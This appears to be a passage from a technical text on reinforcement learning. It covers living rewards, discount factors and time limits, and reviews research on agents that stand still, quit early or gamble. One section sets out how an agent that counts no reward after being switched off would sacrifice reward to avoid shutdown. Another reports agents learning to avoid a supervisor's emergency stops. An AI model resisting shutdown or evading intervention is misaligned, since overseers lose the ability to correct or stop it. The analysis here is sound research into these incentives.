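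Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found standing agents with a very different algorithm. It randomly changes the weights of a simple policy, runs one episode with each change and another with its opposite, and moves the weights in the direction that earned more reward. The living reward in their Humanoid task is 5 per step, so a humanoid that stands for a full episode of 1,000 steps receives 5,000, less a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it falls forward at the end, it receives slightly more than 5,000.

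With the living reward in place, the search found policies that stood still for the full thousand steps. Mania and colleagues call these policies likely local optima, meaning every small change makes them worse although much better policies exist. Their results support this, because when they subtracted the living reward during training and put it back for evaluation, they found policies that averaged more than 11,500 on Humanoid, over twice the return from standing still.

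The search got stuck because a policy that takes a few strides and then falls earns less than one that stands still. A policy that averages 11,500 over 1,000 steps earns 11.5 per step. Even at that rate, a humanoid has to stay up for about 435 steps to match the 5,000 it would get by standing. An early policy that takes a few good strides and falls after 100 steps earns at most about 1,150, so the search discards the change that produced the strides. Without the living reward, standing earns slightly less than zero, so a few strides before a fall can be an improvement.

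A large living reward can also make a weak policy look successful. Mania and colleagues note that other researchers had counted Humanoid as learned at returns of 2,500 or 5,280. A policy that stands still easily passes the lower threshold and comes close to the higher one, so Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000.

They suggest that designers added the bonus to help policies that choose actions partly at random. Such policies keep moving even when their average action would hold the body still, so they may be less likely to settle into standing. The policies in their own search were deterministic, so they lacked this protection.

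### Why designers keep the living reward

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested living rewards of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a two-legged character that moves in a vertical plane. They trained ten agents with each value, then scored them all without the living reward to make the comparison fair. A value of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With 5, the character balanced but never stepped forward. With 0, it learned to fall forward, because a lunge earns some reward for speed and, early in training, the agent has little later reward to lose by falling.

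A simple model shows how the same living reward can suit a skilled walker and trap a clumsy one. Suppose that standing is perfectly safe and earns c per step, while walking earns c + 1 but ends in a fall with probability h on each step. Standing is then worth c/(1 − γ), and walking is worth (c + 1)/(1 − γ(1 − h)). At γ = 0.99, the values are:

| Living reward | Standing | Walking, 1% risk of a fall per step | Walking, 0.1% risk of a fall per step |
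|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100.5 | 182.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 301.5 | 546.0 |

With a living reward of 5, walking is best for the agent that rarely falls, but the clumsier agent does better by standing, which doesn't improve its walking. With a living reward of 1, walking is slightly better even for the clumsy agent. If practice can never make walking safe, for example because the ground is slippery, standing may be the optimal policy.

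How an agent controls its body also affects how easily it learns to stand. In most of these tasks, the agent sets the force at each joint directly. Reda and colleagues also let it choose target angles, with a simple controller supplying the force. An agent can then stand by giving the same output on every step, and agents got stuck standing more often during training, most severely on Walker2D. They overcame this by starting the early training episodes from a wider range of poses. Neither change altered the size of the living reward, so the comparison supports treating this kind of standing as a bias in learning. However, they tested only one algorithm on fairly simple simulated bodies, so a living reward of 1 is not a general recommendation.

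Living rewards are still used. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains locomotion from human motion, gives the agent a constant reward on every step to discourage early termination and make the total reward positive. This guards against the failure in Kobayashi's experiments, where agents with only negative rewards learned to fall as soon as they could. A designer who removes a living reward because the robot stands still should therefore check that the remaining rewards are not mostly negative.

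### Death and the zero point of reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* derives its results on death by checking whether the value of continuing is above or below zero. The main ones are for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always chooses the action with the highest expected return.

The paper proves that every policy has the same value in its model as in one where death leads to an absorbing state with reward zero. An action that is certain to kill the agent immediately is therefore worth zero. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids the fatal action whenever another action has a nonzero value, because that value must be positive. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive is worth less than zero, so the agent chooses the fatal one. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough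 to reverse the agent's behaviour.

The paper calls this effect surprising, but it does not depend on the agent being especially intelligent. The shift in reward stops at death, just as a constant added to each step's reward stops when an ordinary episode ends. The effect disappears if the designer represents death as an explicit state and shifts its reward along with those of the other states.

Two of the assumptions limit what the result implies about agents in general. The first is that all rewards lie on one side of zero. With mixed rewards, the agent's choice depends on whether the total it expects from continuing is positive, so a shift in the rewards reverses the choice only if it moves that total across zero. For example, an agent that earns 0.8 per step still avoids death after a shift of −0.5, because it still earns 0.3 per step.

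The other condition is that death must be certain and immediate. Positive rewards do not make an agent cautious about smaller risks, because it values survival only for the reward that survival brings. Suppose one action is safe and gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and another gives 1 per step but carries a 1% chance of death at each step. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is 10 for repeating the safe action and about 50 for repeating the dangerous one, so the agent takes the risk.

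Agents that have to learn about their environment can behave differently. The paper also studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that initially assigns some probability to every computable environment and updates those probabilities as it observes. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a danger, it becomes more confident that the danger was not real. For example, suppose an agent considers it equally likely that an action is harmless or that it has a one in ten chance of killing the agent each time. If the action is dangerous and the agent survives it 20 times, the probability it assigns to the danger falls from 50% to about 11%, although the true risk has not changed.

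In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course it follows goes to zero, whatever the true chance. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. This complicates the paper's proposal to use negative rewards as a safety measure, because an agent that sought death and survived several attempts would come to regard those methods as harmless and might look for others.

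These agents are also impossible to compute, as the paper acknowledges, so its theorems do not predict what any particular trained system will do. The comparison with zero applies much more widely. If an operator switches an agent off and the algorithm counts no reward after that point, being switched off has a value of zero, just as death does. At γ = 0.99, an agent that receives 0.1 per step would give up as much as 10 in discounted reward to prevent it.

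### When an expert's stop ends the episode

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested what happens when stopping an agent ends its episode. They studied a robot that learns from a supervisor that triggers an emergency stop when the robot behaves unacceptably but does not show it what to do instead. In their experiments, the supervisor was a program that already performed the task well.

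The method starts from a prior policy learned by copying demonstrations and adjusts it with a residual reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. The agent also earns reward for acting as the prior policy would, so that it keeps what it knows about the task. If the residual reward is always zero, the agent should have no incentive to depart from the prior policy.

They ran this case on Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad. The residual reward was zero throughout and the agent received no penalty for being stopped, but each intervention counted as a termination. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate at landing collapsed.

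The cause is the target towards which the algorithm moves its estimates. The target is normally the reward plus γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, but after a termination it is the reward alone. If the residual reward is zero, a stop therefore lowers the target from γV(s′) to 0. With V(s′) at 20 and γ at 0.99, being stopped reduces the target by 19.8, nearly twenty times the explicit penalty of 1 that the method normally uses.

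This explanation requires V(s′) to be positive, which is not obvious. In the exact version of the method, the agent is penalized for departing from the prior policy and earns zero if it follows that policy exactly. A perfect copy of the prior policy would therefore expect zero from continuing and would lose nothing by being stopped. The working version approximates the prior policy and automatically adjusts the size of a bonus for varied actions, so the terms need not cancel. A small positive amount left over on each step would act as a living reward that nobody had chosen, and this is a likely reason for the result.

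Pronovost and colleagues solved the problem by treating an intervention as a truncation. The episode still ends, but the target keeps the term γV(s′), as if the agent had continued from the next state. With the normal penalty, the target after an intervention changes from −1 to −1 + γV(s′). The agent then loses only 1 for being stopped, without also losing the value of the future it misses, so the designer controls how strongly it avoids interventions. In a Lunar Lander comparison that used truncation and the normal penalty, the method succeeded in 99% of landings.

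Stops still hinder learning under truncation, because the agent doesn't experience what would have come later in the episode. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by adding needless stops at random. The method still succeeded 91% of the time when stops were frequent enough to interrupt about 90% of otherwise successful episodes, but its success rate fell to 61% when they were frequent enough to interrupt 99%.

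Truncation also can't specify the task. In another Lunar Lander experiment, the supervisor intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Its reward was −1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, so hovering scored as well as a perfect landing. The agent that was also rewarded for following the prior policy learned to avoid interventions and land.

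## How does the discount factor change which outcome is best?

The thresholds for quitting and stalling both depend on the discount factor. When ordinary steps earn nothing, discounting also makes it best for an agent to collect a positive reward as soon as it can. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 10 is worth only about 3.7 after a delay of a hundred steps.

The same weights favor putting off a loss that the agent cannot avoid, because a loss of 10 shrinks to 3.7 over the same delay. Suppose a robot has to replace a part at some point, which incurs a loss of 10. Without discounting, it has no reason to prefer one moment to another. At γ = 0.99, waiting one step reduces the discounted loss by 0.1, and if nothing ever forces the replacement, the best plan is never to do it. The robot would accept a penalty of just under 0.1 per step to keep waiting, by the stalling condition with R = −10.

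### Discounting as a chance of ending at every step

Discounting can describe an agent that prefers earlier rewards, or one that is indifferent to delay but may be cut off at any step. If rewards keep their full weight but the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever the agent does, the probability that it is still running k steps later is γ^k. A reward of r at that point therefore adds γ^k·r to the expected return, as it would under discounting. At γ = 0.99, the chance of ending is 1% per step and the average episode lasts 100 steps.

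Both descriptions give every policy the same expected return, so they have the same optimal policies. The second description makes it easier to judge whether γ suits a task. At γ = 0.99, an agent plans as if it had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting another 1,000 steps, which is a poor description of a machine that runs for days.

Designers can count the same risk twice if they represent it through both episode termination and discounting. A probability p of stopping at each step combines with the discount factor γ into a single discount of (1 − p)γ, as *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves for a phase of behaviour that stops at a random time. Suppose a simulator represents breakdowns by ending the episode with a 1% chance per step. If the designer also sets γ to 0.99 to account for breakdowns, the effective discount is 0.9801, and the agent looks about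 half as far ahead as the designer intended.

### The switching point

Suppose an agent can have a reward of r₁ after t₁ steps or a larger reward of r₂ after t₂ steps, but not both, and nothing else differs. The two choices are equally good when

r₁·γ^t₁ = r₂·γ^t₂.

Dividing both sides by r₂·γ^t₁ leaves γ^(t₂ − t₁) = r₁/r₂, so the preference switches at

γ* = (r₁/r₂)^(1/(t₂ − t₁)).

Below γ*, the early reward is better, and above it, the late one is. (Here t counts steps of delay. Under the first section's formula for the return, each exponent would be one lower, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

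A reward of 1 at step 10 and a reward of 5 at step 100 have equal discounted value at γ* = 0.2^(1/90), or about 0.982. At γ = 0.98, the early reward is worth 0.82 and the late one 0.66. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.90 and 1.83. The best choice therefore switches from the early reward to the late one between two settings that an engineer might treat as interchangeable.

Knox gives a smaller example in a continuing task. From one state, the agent can take a left loop, with a reward of 1 on the first step, or a right loop, with no reward on the first step and 2 on the second. The loops are equally long, so repeating them scales both values by the same factor, and the choice depends only on comparing 1 with 2γ. The agent goes left if γ is below 0.5 and right if γ is above it.

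With more than two rewards, the preference can switch more than once as γ increases. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch is best at very low and very high values of γ and the right branch is best in between. The same pattern occurs if the left branch gives a reward of 1 now and 3.5 two steps later, and the right branch gives 4 after one step. The left branch is then better when γ is below about 0.37 or above about 0.77. Testing an agent only at a low and a high γ would miss the range where the right branch is better.

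The formula also applies to losses, but the preference reverses, so a low enough γ makes the agent choose a larger, later loss over a smaller, earlier one. If a repair gives a reward of −1 at step 10 and skipping it leads to a breakdown with a reward of −5 at step 100, the agent skips the repair when γ is below 0.982. Longer delays can make severe harm almost irrelevant. At γ = 0.99, a harm of 100 that comes 1,000 steps later counts as 100 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.004, so the agent would cause it for an immediate gain of 0.005. At γ = 0.999, the same harm counts as about 37.

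### Why a discounted goal reward does not minimise average time

A designer who wants an agent to reach a goal quickly may give it a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and rely on discounting to favor speed. Reaching the goal sooner then earns a higher discounted return, but the policy with the highest expected discounted return may not have the lowest average time to the goal.

Suppose one route always takes 10 steps. Another takes 1 step or 21 steps with equal probability, so it averages 11. At γ = 0.9, the certain route scores 0.9^10, or 0.349, and the gamble scores (0.9 + 0.9^21)/2, or 0.505. The agent prefers the gamble because γ^T, the score for arriving at step T, falls steeply at first and then flattens. Arriving at step 1 instead of step 10 gains 0.551, while arriving at step 21 instead of step 10 loses only 0.239.

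| Reward rule | Certain 10 steps | 1 or 21 steps | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.505 | Gamble |
| −1 per step, γ = 0.9 | −6.51 | −4.95 | Gamble |
| −1 per step, no discounting | −10 | −11 | Certain |

To minimise average time, the designer has to replace the goal reward with a step penalty and also remove the discounting. As the second row shows, the penalty alone doesn't change how the routes rank, because at γ = 0.9 a penalty of 1 per step is equivalent to a terminal reward of 10.

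The gamble is the right choice for some tasks. If something outside the agent's control has a 10% chance of ending the attempt at each step, the gamble raises the probability of reaching the goal before that happens from 0.349 to 0.505. A designer who cares about average time doesn't have this reason to prefer the gamble.

The conflict disappears as γ approaches 1, because γ^T is then close to 1 − (1 − γ)T and the agent in effect compares average times. In this example, the certain route becomes better when γ reaches about 0.98. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for three policies, two that always succeed but differ in average length and one that succeeds less often. Above some threshold for γ, the shorter reliable policy is best. The threshold depends on the policies available, so a γ high enough for one task may be too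 low for another.

### What γ means in seconds

A discount factor such as 0.99 is hard to judge without knowing how long a step lasts. Knox recommends calculating how far in the future a reward keeps only 10% of its value. Solving γ^k = 0.1 gives k = ln 0.1/ln γ, which is about 229 steps at γ = 0.99. Self-driving systems often use steps of 0.1 seconds, so this is 22.9 seconds. The same calculation for other values gives:

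| γ | Time until 10% remains | Until 1% remains | Until 0.1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 s | 4.4 s | 6.6 s |
| 0.99 | 22.9 s | 45.8 s | 68.7 s |
| 0.999 | 230 s | 460 s | 690 s |

Knox concludes that even at γ = 0.99, events a minute away probably have a negligible effect on a driving agent's value estimates. Rewards that far ahead are multiplied by about 0.0024, so a reward of 1 would hardly matter, but a penalty of 1,000 would still lower the estimate by about 2.4.

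Changing the step length changes the objective unless the designer also adjusts γ. Suppose a robot can earn either 1 after one second or 5 after ten seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, these rewards come after 10 and 100 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the robot waits for the larger one. If an engineer shortens the step to 0.05 seconds to make the robot's movements smoother, the rewards come after 20 and 200 steps. Waiting is now better only if γ is above about 0.991, so the robot takes the smaller reward.

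To keep the same discount per second, the engineer should raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. Here that gives 0.99^0.5, or about 0.995. The engineer should also roughly halve any step penalty or living reward, because the robot now receives it twice as often.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares this dependence on step length to the difference between monthly and annual interest rates. He also notes that values are very sensitive to γ near 1. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward that never ends by over 10%, because 1/(1 − γ) rises from 100 to about 111.

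### The task's discount and the algorithm's

Knox argues that designers should define all episodic tasks without discounting, for two reasons. People don't appear to judge outcomes by exponential discounting, so using it can make the task match their preferences less well. Discounting also makes returns harder to interpret. If a win gives a reward of 1 and any other outcome gives 0, the undiscounted expected return is the probability of winning. But at γ = 0.99, an expected return of 0.67 could mean a certain win after 40 steps or a two-in-three chance of an immediate one.

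Without discounting, the designer has to express any preference about timing as an explicit reward or penalty. Any reward for staying alive can then make stalling the best plan, so Knox's advice suits tasks where the agent gains nothing by avoiding the end of the episode.

The algorithm can still use discounting during training. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports that practitioners of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, generally find that a lower γ makes performance much more stable, even if the task itself has no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) also reports that larger discount factors made learning less stable, though they helped with long-term planning, in agents that adjust the settings of a search algorithm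 while it runs. These agents learned most effectively with the default of 0.99 and a shifted reward.

A lower γ can help by acting as a form of regularisation, which restrains a model so that it fits less of the noise in its data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) analyses temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. For a basic version, it proves that lowering γ is equivalent to keeping the original γ and adding a penalty on the square of each value estimate, after some rescaling of the rewards and the learning rate. For example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect as adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared estimate.

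They tested this on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience, and scored the trained agents on undiscounted reward. With the full 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, although results varied widely between robots. Because every agent was scored without discounting, this is good evidence that a lower γ can help an algorithm with an undiscounted task. But these robots earn reward for moving on nearly every step, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where one late outcome matters most.

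An explanation based on planning leads to a similar conclusion. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that when an agent plans with a model of its environment learned from limited data, lowering γ has the same effect on the best policy as mixing that model with one in which every next state is equally likely. For example, planning at 0.9 gives the same best policy as planning at 0.99 while expecting to land in a random state on about 9% of steps. The agent then relies less on long chains of predictions, which its limited data may not support.

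*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers learning from a fixed dataset, derives a performance bound that includes both this benefit and a drawback. Lowering γ helps more when the dataset is small or covers the possible situations poorly, but it also biases the policy away from the best one for the task. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for agents judged without discounting. Bounds like these limit how badly an agent can do, so the γ that gives the lowest bound may not give the best performance.

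More data reduces the need for a low γ but doesn't correct the bias that a low γ causes. Suppose a task's return is undiscounted and the agent can get a reward of 1 at step 10 or 5 at step 100. An algorithm using γ = 0.98 will settle on the smaller reward however long it trains, because that choice maximizes the discounted return. An engineer who sees the agent ignoring the larger reward should check γ before adding more training.

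Other kinds of regularisation may give some of the same stability without changing the objective. Amit and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, the adjustable numbers in a value model, while keeping γ high. This worked about as well as lowering γ in small gridworlds, but on the simulated robots it helped more in some cases and less in others.

### Continuing tasks and average reward

The discount is harder to leave out in a continuing task, where it keeps the total reward finite. But *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is the wrong way to define such a task if the agent uses function approximation, meaning a compact formula, such as a neural network, in place of a table.

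Their argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy in a continuing task, which is a policy that does at least as well as every other from every state. In a finite task, such a policy always exists if the agent can represent any policy. But a network may not be able to represent it, and among the policies it can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others, in which case the definition doesn't identify a best policy. For example, a network that can't tell two locations apart has to choose the same move in both, even if the best move is left in one and right in the other.

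The designer could choose the best policy by averaging each policy's discounted value over states, but the result depends on how much weight each state gets. In a task that never ends, counting only the starting states gives too much weight to the beginning, and the agent may never return to those states. Naik and colleagues find it more natural to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run.

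With those weights, the discount factor no longer affects the ranking. If the agent's current state follows its long-run distribution, so does its state after every later step. Its expected reward on each step is therefore the policy's long-run average, r̄, and its expected discounted return is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is 10r̄, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100r̄, so both discount factors give the same ranking of policies, by average reward. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should optimize average reward directly. Average reward gives each policy a single number, so a set of policies can be ranked even if the network cannot represent the best policy overall.

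Ordinary discounted algorithms such as Q-learning still pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state, so their choices depend on γ and may not maximise average reward. In Knox's example, the left loop earns an average of 0.5 per step and the right loop earns 1, but at γ = 0.4 such an algorithm goes left.

Raising γ far enough solves this in theory. Every finite task has a critical discount factor above which the policy with the highest discounted value also has the highest average reward. A policy that stays optimal for every γ from some point up to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. If a reward of 5 comes 1,000 steps after a reward of 1, rather than 90 steps after it, the γ above which the later reward is worth more rises from 0.982 to about 0.998.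 Many algorithms also become unstable as γ approaches 1.

Naik and colleagues point to existing average-reward algorithms as evidence that their proposal is practical. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) is less optimistic and describes the design of such algorithms for deep reinforcement learning as an open problem. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) renews the case for average reward, partly because differences in value between actions can become too small for a network to distinguish over long planning horizons. (Reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward, addresses a related difficulty within discounted learning.)

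Average reward, however, ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times. The harm of 100 that counted as 0.004 at γ = 0.99 would count as zero if it happened once and did not affect the agent's later rewards. Average reward therefore suits tasks where only long-run performance matters, such as routing internet traffic, but not tasks where a single accident would be unacceptable.

### Discounts that vary from step to step

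A single γ discounts every step by the same factor. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) proposes a discount that depends on the transition, meaning the current state, the action and the next state. A reward's weight is then the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. An episode ends with a transition whose discount is zero, which removes all later rewards from the return. That transition can lead straight to the next starting state, so no imaginary absorbing state is needed.

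In White's example, a taxi must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. It loses 1 on most steps and more when it turns, especially with the passenger aboard. Setting the discount to zero at the pickup splits the job into two parts, but the taxi then ignores which way it will need to face after the pickup. This gave a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, later penalties counted enough for the taxi to approach from a better direction, and the total improved to −7.7.

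A third version applied the zero discount to a state instead of a transition, so it took effect whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger aboard. The taxi collected the passenger, then repeatedly drove away and came back, never reaching the destination. Each time it came back, the zero discount removed all later penalties from the calculation, so going back had a higher calculated return than finishing the trip. This is the same incentive as the one to quit under a step penalty, except that the taxi keeps receiving penalties and only the calculated return leaves them out. Applying the zero discount to the act of picking up the passenger prevents this, because the taxi cannot repeat that act while the passenger is aboard.

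Pitis also supports varying discounts, but argues from the preferences a rational agent could have. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can jump down a level but never climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps, and shows that no fixed γ below 1 can reproduce all seven utilities with one state per path. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the high path and the four mixed routes give the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which ranks the middle path above the low one even though its utility is lower.

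Pitis uses seven axioms about rational choice to derive a rule in which an action's value is its reward plus a discount times the expected value of what follows. The discount can depend on the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 on some steps, provided that distant outcomes eventually lose their influence.

He also proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function gives the optimal policy its correct value and keeps it optimal. A fixed discount may therefore be enough for an agent that finds the best policy. But it can still rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, and an agent that is still learning has to choose among them. Constructing the reward function also requires knowing the optimal values first, so the proof is of little practical use to designers.

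*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) builds on both proposals and gives the conditions under which a reward and a transition-dependent discount between 0 and 1 can express somebody's goals. The person's preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. In addition, when the same transition is added before two different futures, the strength of the preference between them must be multiplied by a factor that depends only on the transition. That factor is the discount. If adding a step before both futures reduces the difference in their value from 10 to 9, the discount for that step is 0.9. If the difference stays at 10, the discount is 1.

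On this account, the discount is part of the designer's goal, so convenience in training is no reason to choose a particular value for the task. Some goals can violate the standard axioms. Bowling and colleagues give the example of maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Changing γ, even separately for each transition, does not in general turn such a goal into an ordinary reward-maximisation task.

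## What does a time limit teach an agent?

A time limit removes all rewards after a certain step, whereas discounting reduces later rewards gradually. Designers often stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps, such as 1,000, to keep a lost agent from wandering indefinitely and to expose it to a wider range of situations through frequent restarts. What the agent should learn from the stop depends on whether the limit is part of the task or only part of the training.

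### Limits in the task and limits in the training

In a match that lasts exactly 90 minutes, the time limit is part of the task and nothing after it counts, so reaching it is a termination. If a robot is supposed to keep walking indefinitely but its trainer resets the simulator every 1,000 steps, the reset is a truncation, because the robot could have gone on earning reward.

If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues propose giving the agent the remaining time as an input, because it is part of the agent's situation. They call this time-awareness. If the limit is used only for training, they propose that the algorithm learn as if the episode had continued, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

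Bootstrapping lets an algorithm learn from each step without waiting for the episode to finish. It uses its own estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards still to come. After each step, it moves its estimate for the current state towards a target y:

- at a termination, y = r
- at any other step, including a truncation, y = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the latest reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. If the time limit is part of the task, the first rule applies when time runs out, and V also depends on the remaining time.

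A common mistake is to treat a truncation as a termination, as happened with the supervisor's stops in the Lunar Lander experiment. Pronovost and colleagues also object to this because it changes how one state leads to another, which their proofs assume stays fixed.

### How the sign of the reward decides the damage

Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step it idles and 2 for each step it moves, and the penalties stop when it reaches a goal 60 steps away. The trainer cuts each episode at step 100, and γ is 0.99. The discounted penalties for moving to the goal total 2(1 − 0.99^60)/0.01, or about 91. If the algorithm treats the cut as a termination, the penalties for idling until step 100 appear to total (1 − 0.99^100)/0.01, or about 63, so the agent idles.

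The time limit applies only in training, and an agent that idled forever would incur a total penalty of 100. If the algorithm treats the cutoff as a truncation, the best policy is to move.

With positive rewards and the same discount factor of 0.99, a time limit can cause the opposite fault. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step indefinitely if it runs a machine gently. If it runs the machine hard, it earns 2 per step, but the machine wears out after 60 steps and the episode ends. The discounted return is 100 for running it gently and about 91 for running it hard. If the algorithm treats a time limit at step 100 as a termination, the return for running it gently appears to be only about 63, so the agent learns to run the machine hard.

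| Rewards | How the algorithm treats the cut | Option that lasts | Option that ends after 60 steps | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Termination | −63 | −91 | Idle |
| Negative | Truncation | −100 | −91 | Move to the goal |
| Positive | Termination | 63 | 91 | Run the machine hard |
| Positive | Truncation | 100 | 91 | Run the machine gently |

Treating a time limit as the end of the task means counting all later rewards as zero. When rewards are negative, the agent learns to put off necessary work until the time limit, because penalties after it aren't counted. When rewards are positive, the agent undervalues anything that would have continued past the limit. The error does little harm if the later rewards would have added up to about zero.

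More training does not correct the fault, but a longer limit can help because discounting shrinks the effect of a distant cutoff. In the idling example, moving looks better than idling once the limit is at least 235 steps, provided the agent can tell how far away the cutoff is.

When the time limit is handled correctly, moving at once is only slightly better than idling for one step first, with a total penalty of 90.57 compared with 90.66. An agent with imprecise estimates may therefore still hesitate, but that would be a bias in learning.

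### Contradictory lessons without a clock

In many standard tasks, the agent observes its body and surroundings but not the remaining time, so a state with 900 steps left can look identical to one with a single step left. If each step earns a reward of 1 and reaching the time limit is treated as termination, the first state is worth almost 100 at γ = 0.99 and the second is worth 1. The agent has a single value estimate for both, which updates from the first state raise and updates from the second lower, so it settles on an average that is wrong for each. Without discounting, the two values are 900 and 1, so the errors are much larger.

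To an agent that can't tell how much time is left, a time limit seems to end the episode at random, which can be bad or good for the agent. Pardo and colleagues point out that the apparent risk depends on the agent's behaviour. If an agent stays in its starting state for an episode of T steps, the chance of the episode ending there appears to be 1/T on each step, but if it always leaves immediately, the chance appears to be zero.

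This makes the idling example worse. If the episode appears to have a 1% chance of ending on every step, the estimated penalty for idling is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, instead of 63. The limit would have to be about 950 steps, instead of 235, before moving looked better.

Three small tasks from the same paper show what an agent loses without a clock. One is the Last Moment problem, a two-state game in which the agent should wait until the final step and then jump. Waiting earns nothing and jumping earns 1, but after jumping the agent loses 1 on every remaining step. A jump on the last step therefore returns 1, a jump one step earlier returns 0, and any earlier jump returns a loss. An agent without a clock can't tell which step is the last, so its best policy is never to jump.

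The Two-Goal gridworld has a goal worth 50 in the top right corner and one worth 20 in the bottom left. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and the episode stops after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on it with Q-learning, starting each episode in a random cell:

- The standard agent had no clock and treated the timeout as a termination. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.
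- The time-aware agent headed for the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed put, which is optimal for a three-step task.
- The agent that bootstrapped at the timeout always headed for the goal worth 50, which is optimal if the task has no limit.

The standard agent goes wrong because bootstrapping spreads value to cells too far from the goal to reach it in time. The cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. In cells further away, a third of the moves end in a timeout and the rest bootstrap from the next cell. By the paper's formula, the value is about 31 at two moves from that goal and about 12 at four moves, even though an episode lasts only three steps. The value also shrinks by more than a third with each move, so the agent can prefer a small goal nearby to a larger one further away. For example, an agent two moves from the goal worth 20 and five from the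 goal worth 50 would value them at about 12 and 7.

Methods that sum the rewards of complete episodes, without bootstrapping, avoid this leak, but they still can't solve the Last Moment problem unless the agent has a clock.

In the Queue of Cars problem, a driver is stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from an exit that gives a reward of 1. The safe action advances the car with probability 0.5. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. With nine steps left, always taking the safe action succeeds about 0.2% of the time and always overtaking about 13%. With unlimited time, the safe action is certain to succeed eventually, while always overtaking succeeds about 35% of the time (assuming the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of cases). A time-aware agent trained with PPO learned to adjust its risks to its position and the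 time left. Agents that could not observe the time left learned various fixed mixtures of the two actions, depending on the random seed.

Many agents that can't observe the remaining time still perform well, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, or the agent may seldom see the same state at different times. An observation, such as distance covered, may also indicate the time. A low discount factor reduces the conflict between value targets for the same state at different times.

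### Simulated robots with a deadline

Pardo and colleagues then compared PPO with and without a clock on 19 standard control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. The clock was one extra input that gave the remaining time on a scale from −1 to 1. They ran ten random seeds per task.

Giving agents a clock improved performance and stability on several tasks. At γ = 0.99, agents without one often kept pace at first but then levelled off, for example on Walker2d and Humanoid. As these agents improved, they fell less often and reached the time limit more often, so they received more contradictory updates. On a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent learned that its expected return falls as time runs out, while the agent without a clock learned a constant value.

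Under a deadline, an agent can score higher without moving better. With a limit of 300 steps on Hopper, the one-legged robot, the time-aware agent hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The agent would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

### Learning to continue past the limit

To train agents for tasks without a deadline, Pardo and colleagues removed the clock and made PPO bootstrap at timeouts. They trained agents on Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. These agents did much better than standard PPO, including a version trained on 1,000-step episodes. In another run, an agent trained on 200-step Hopper episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

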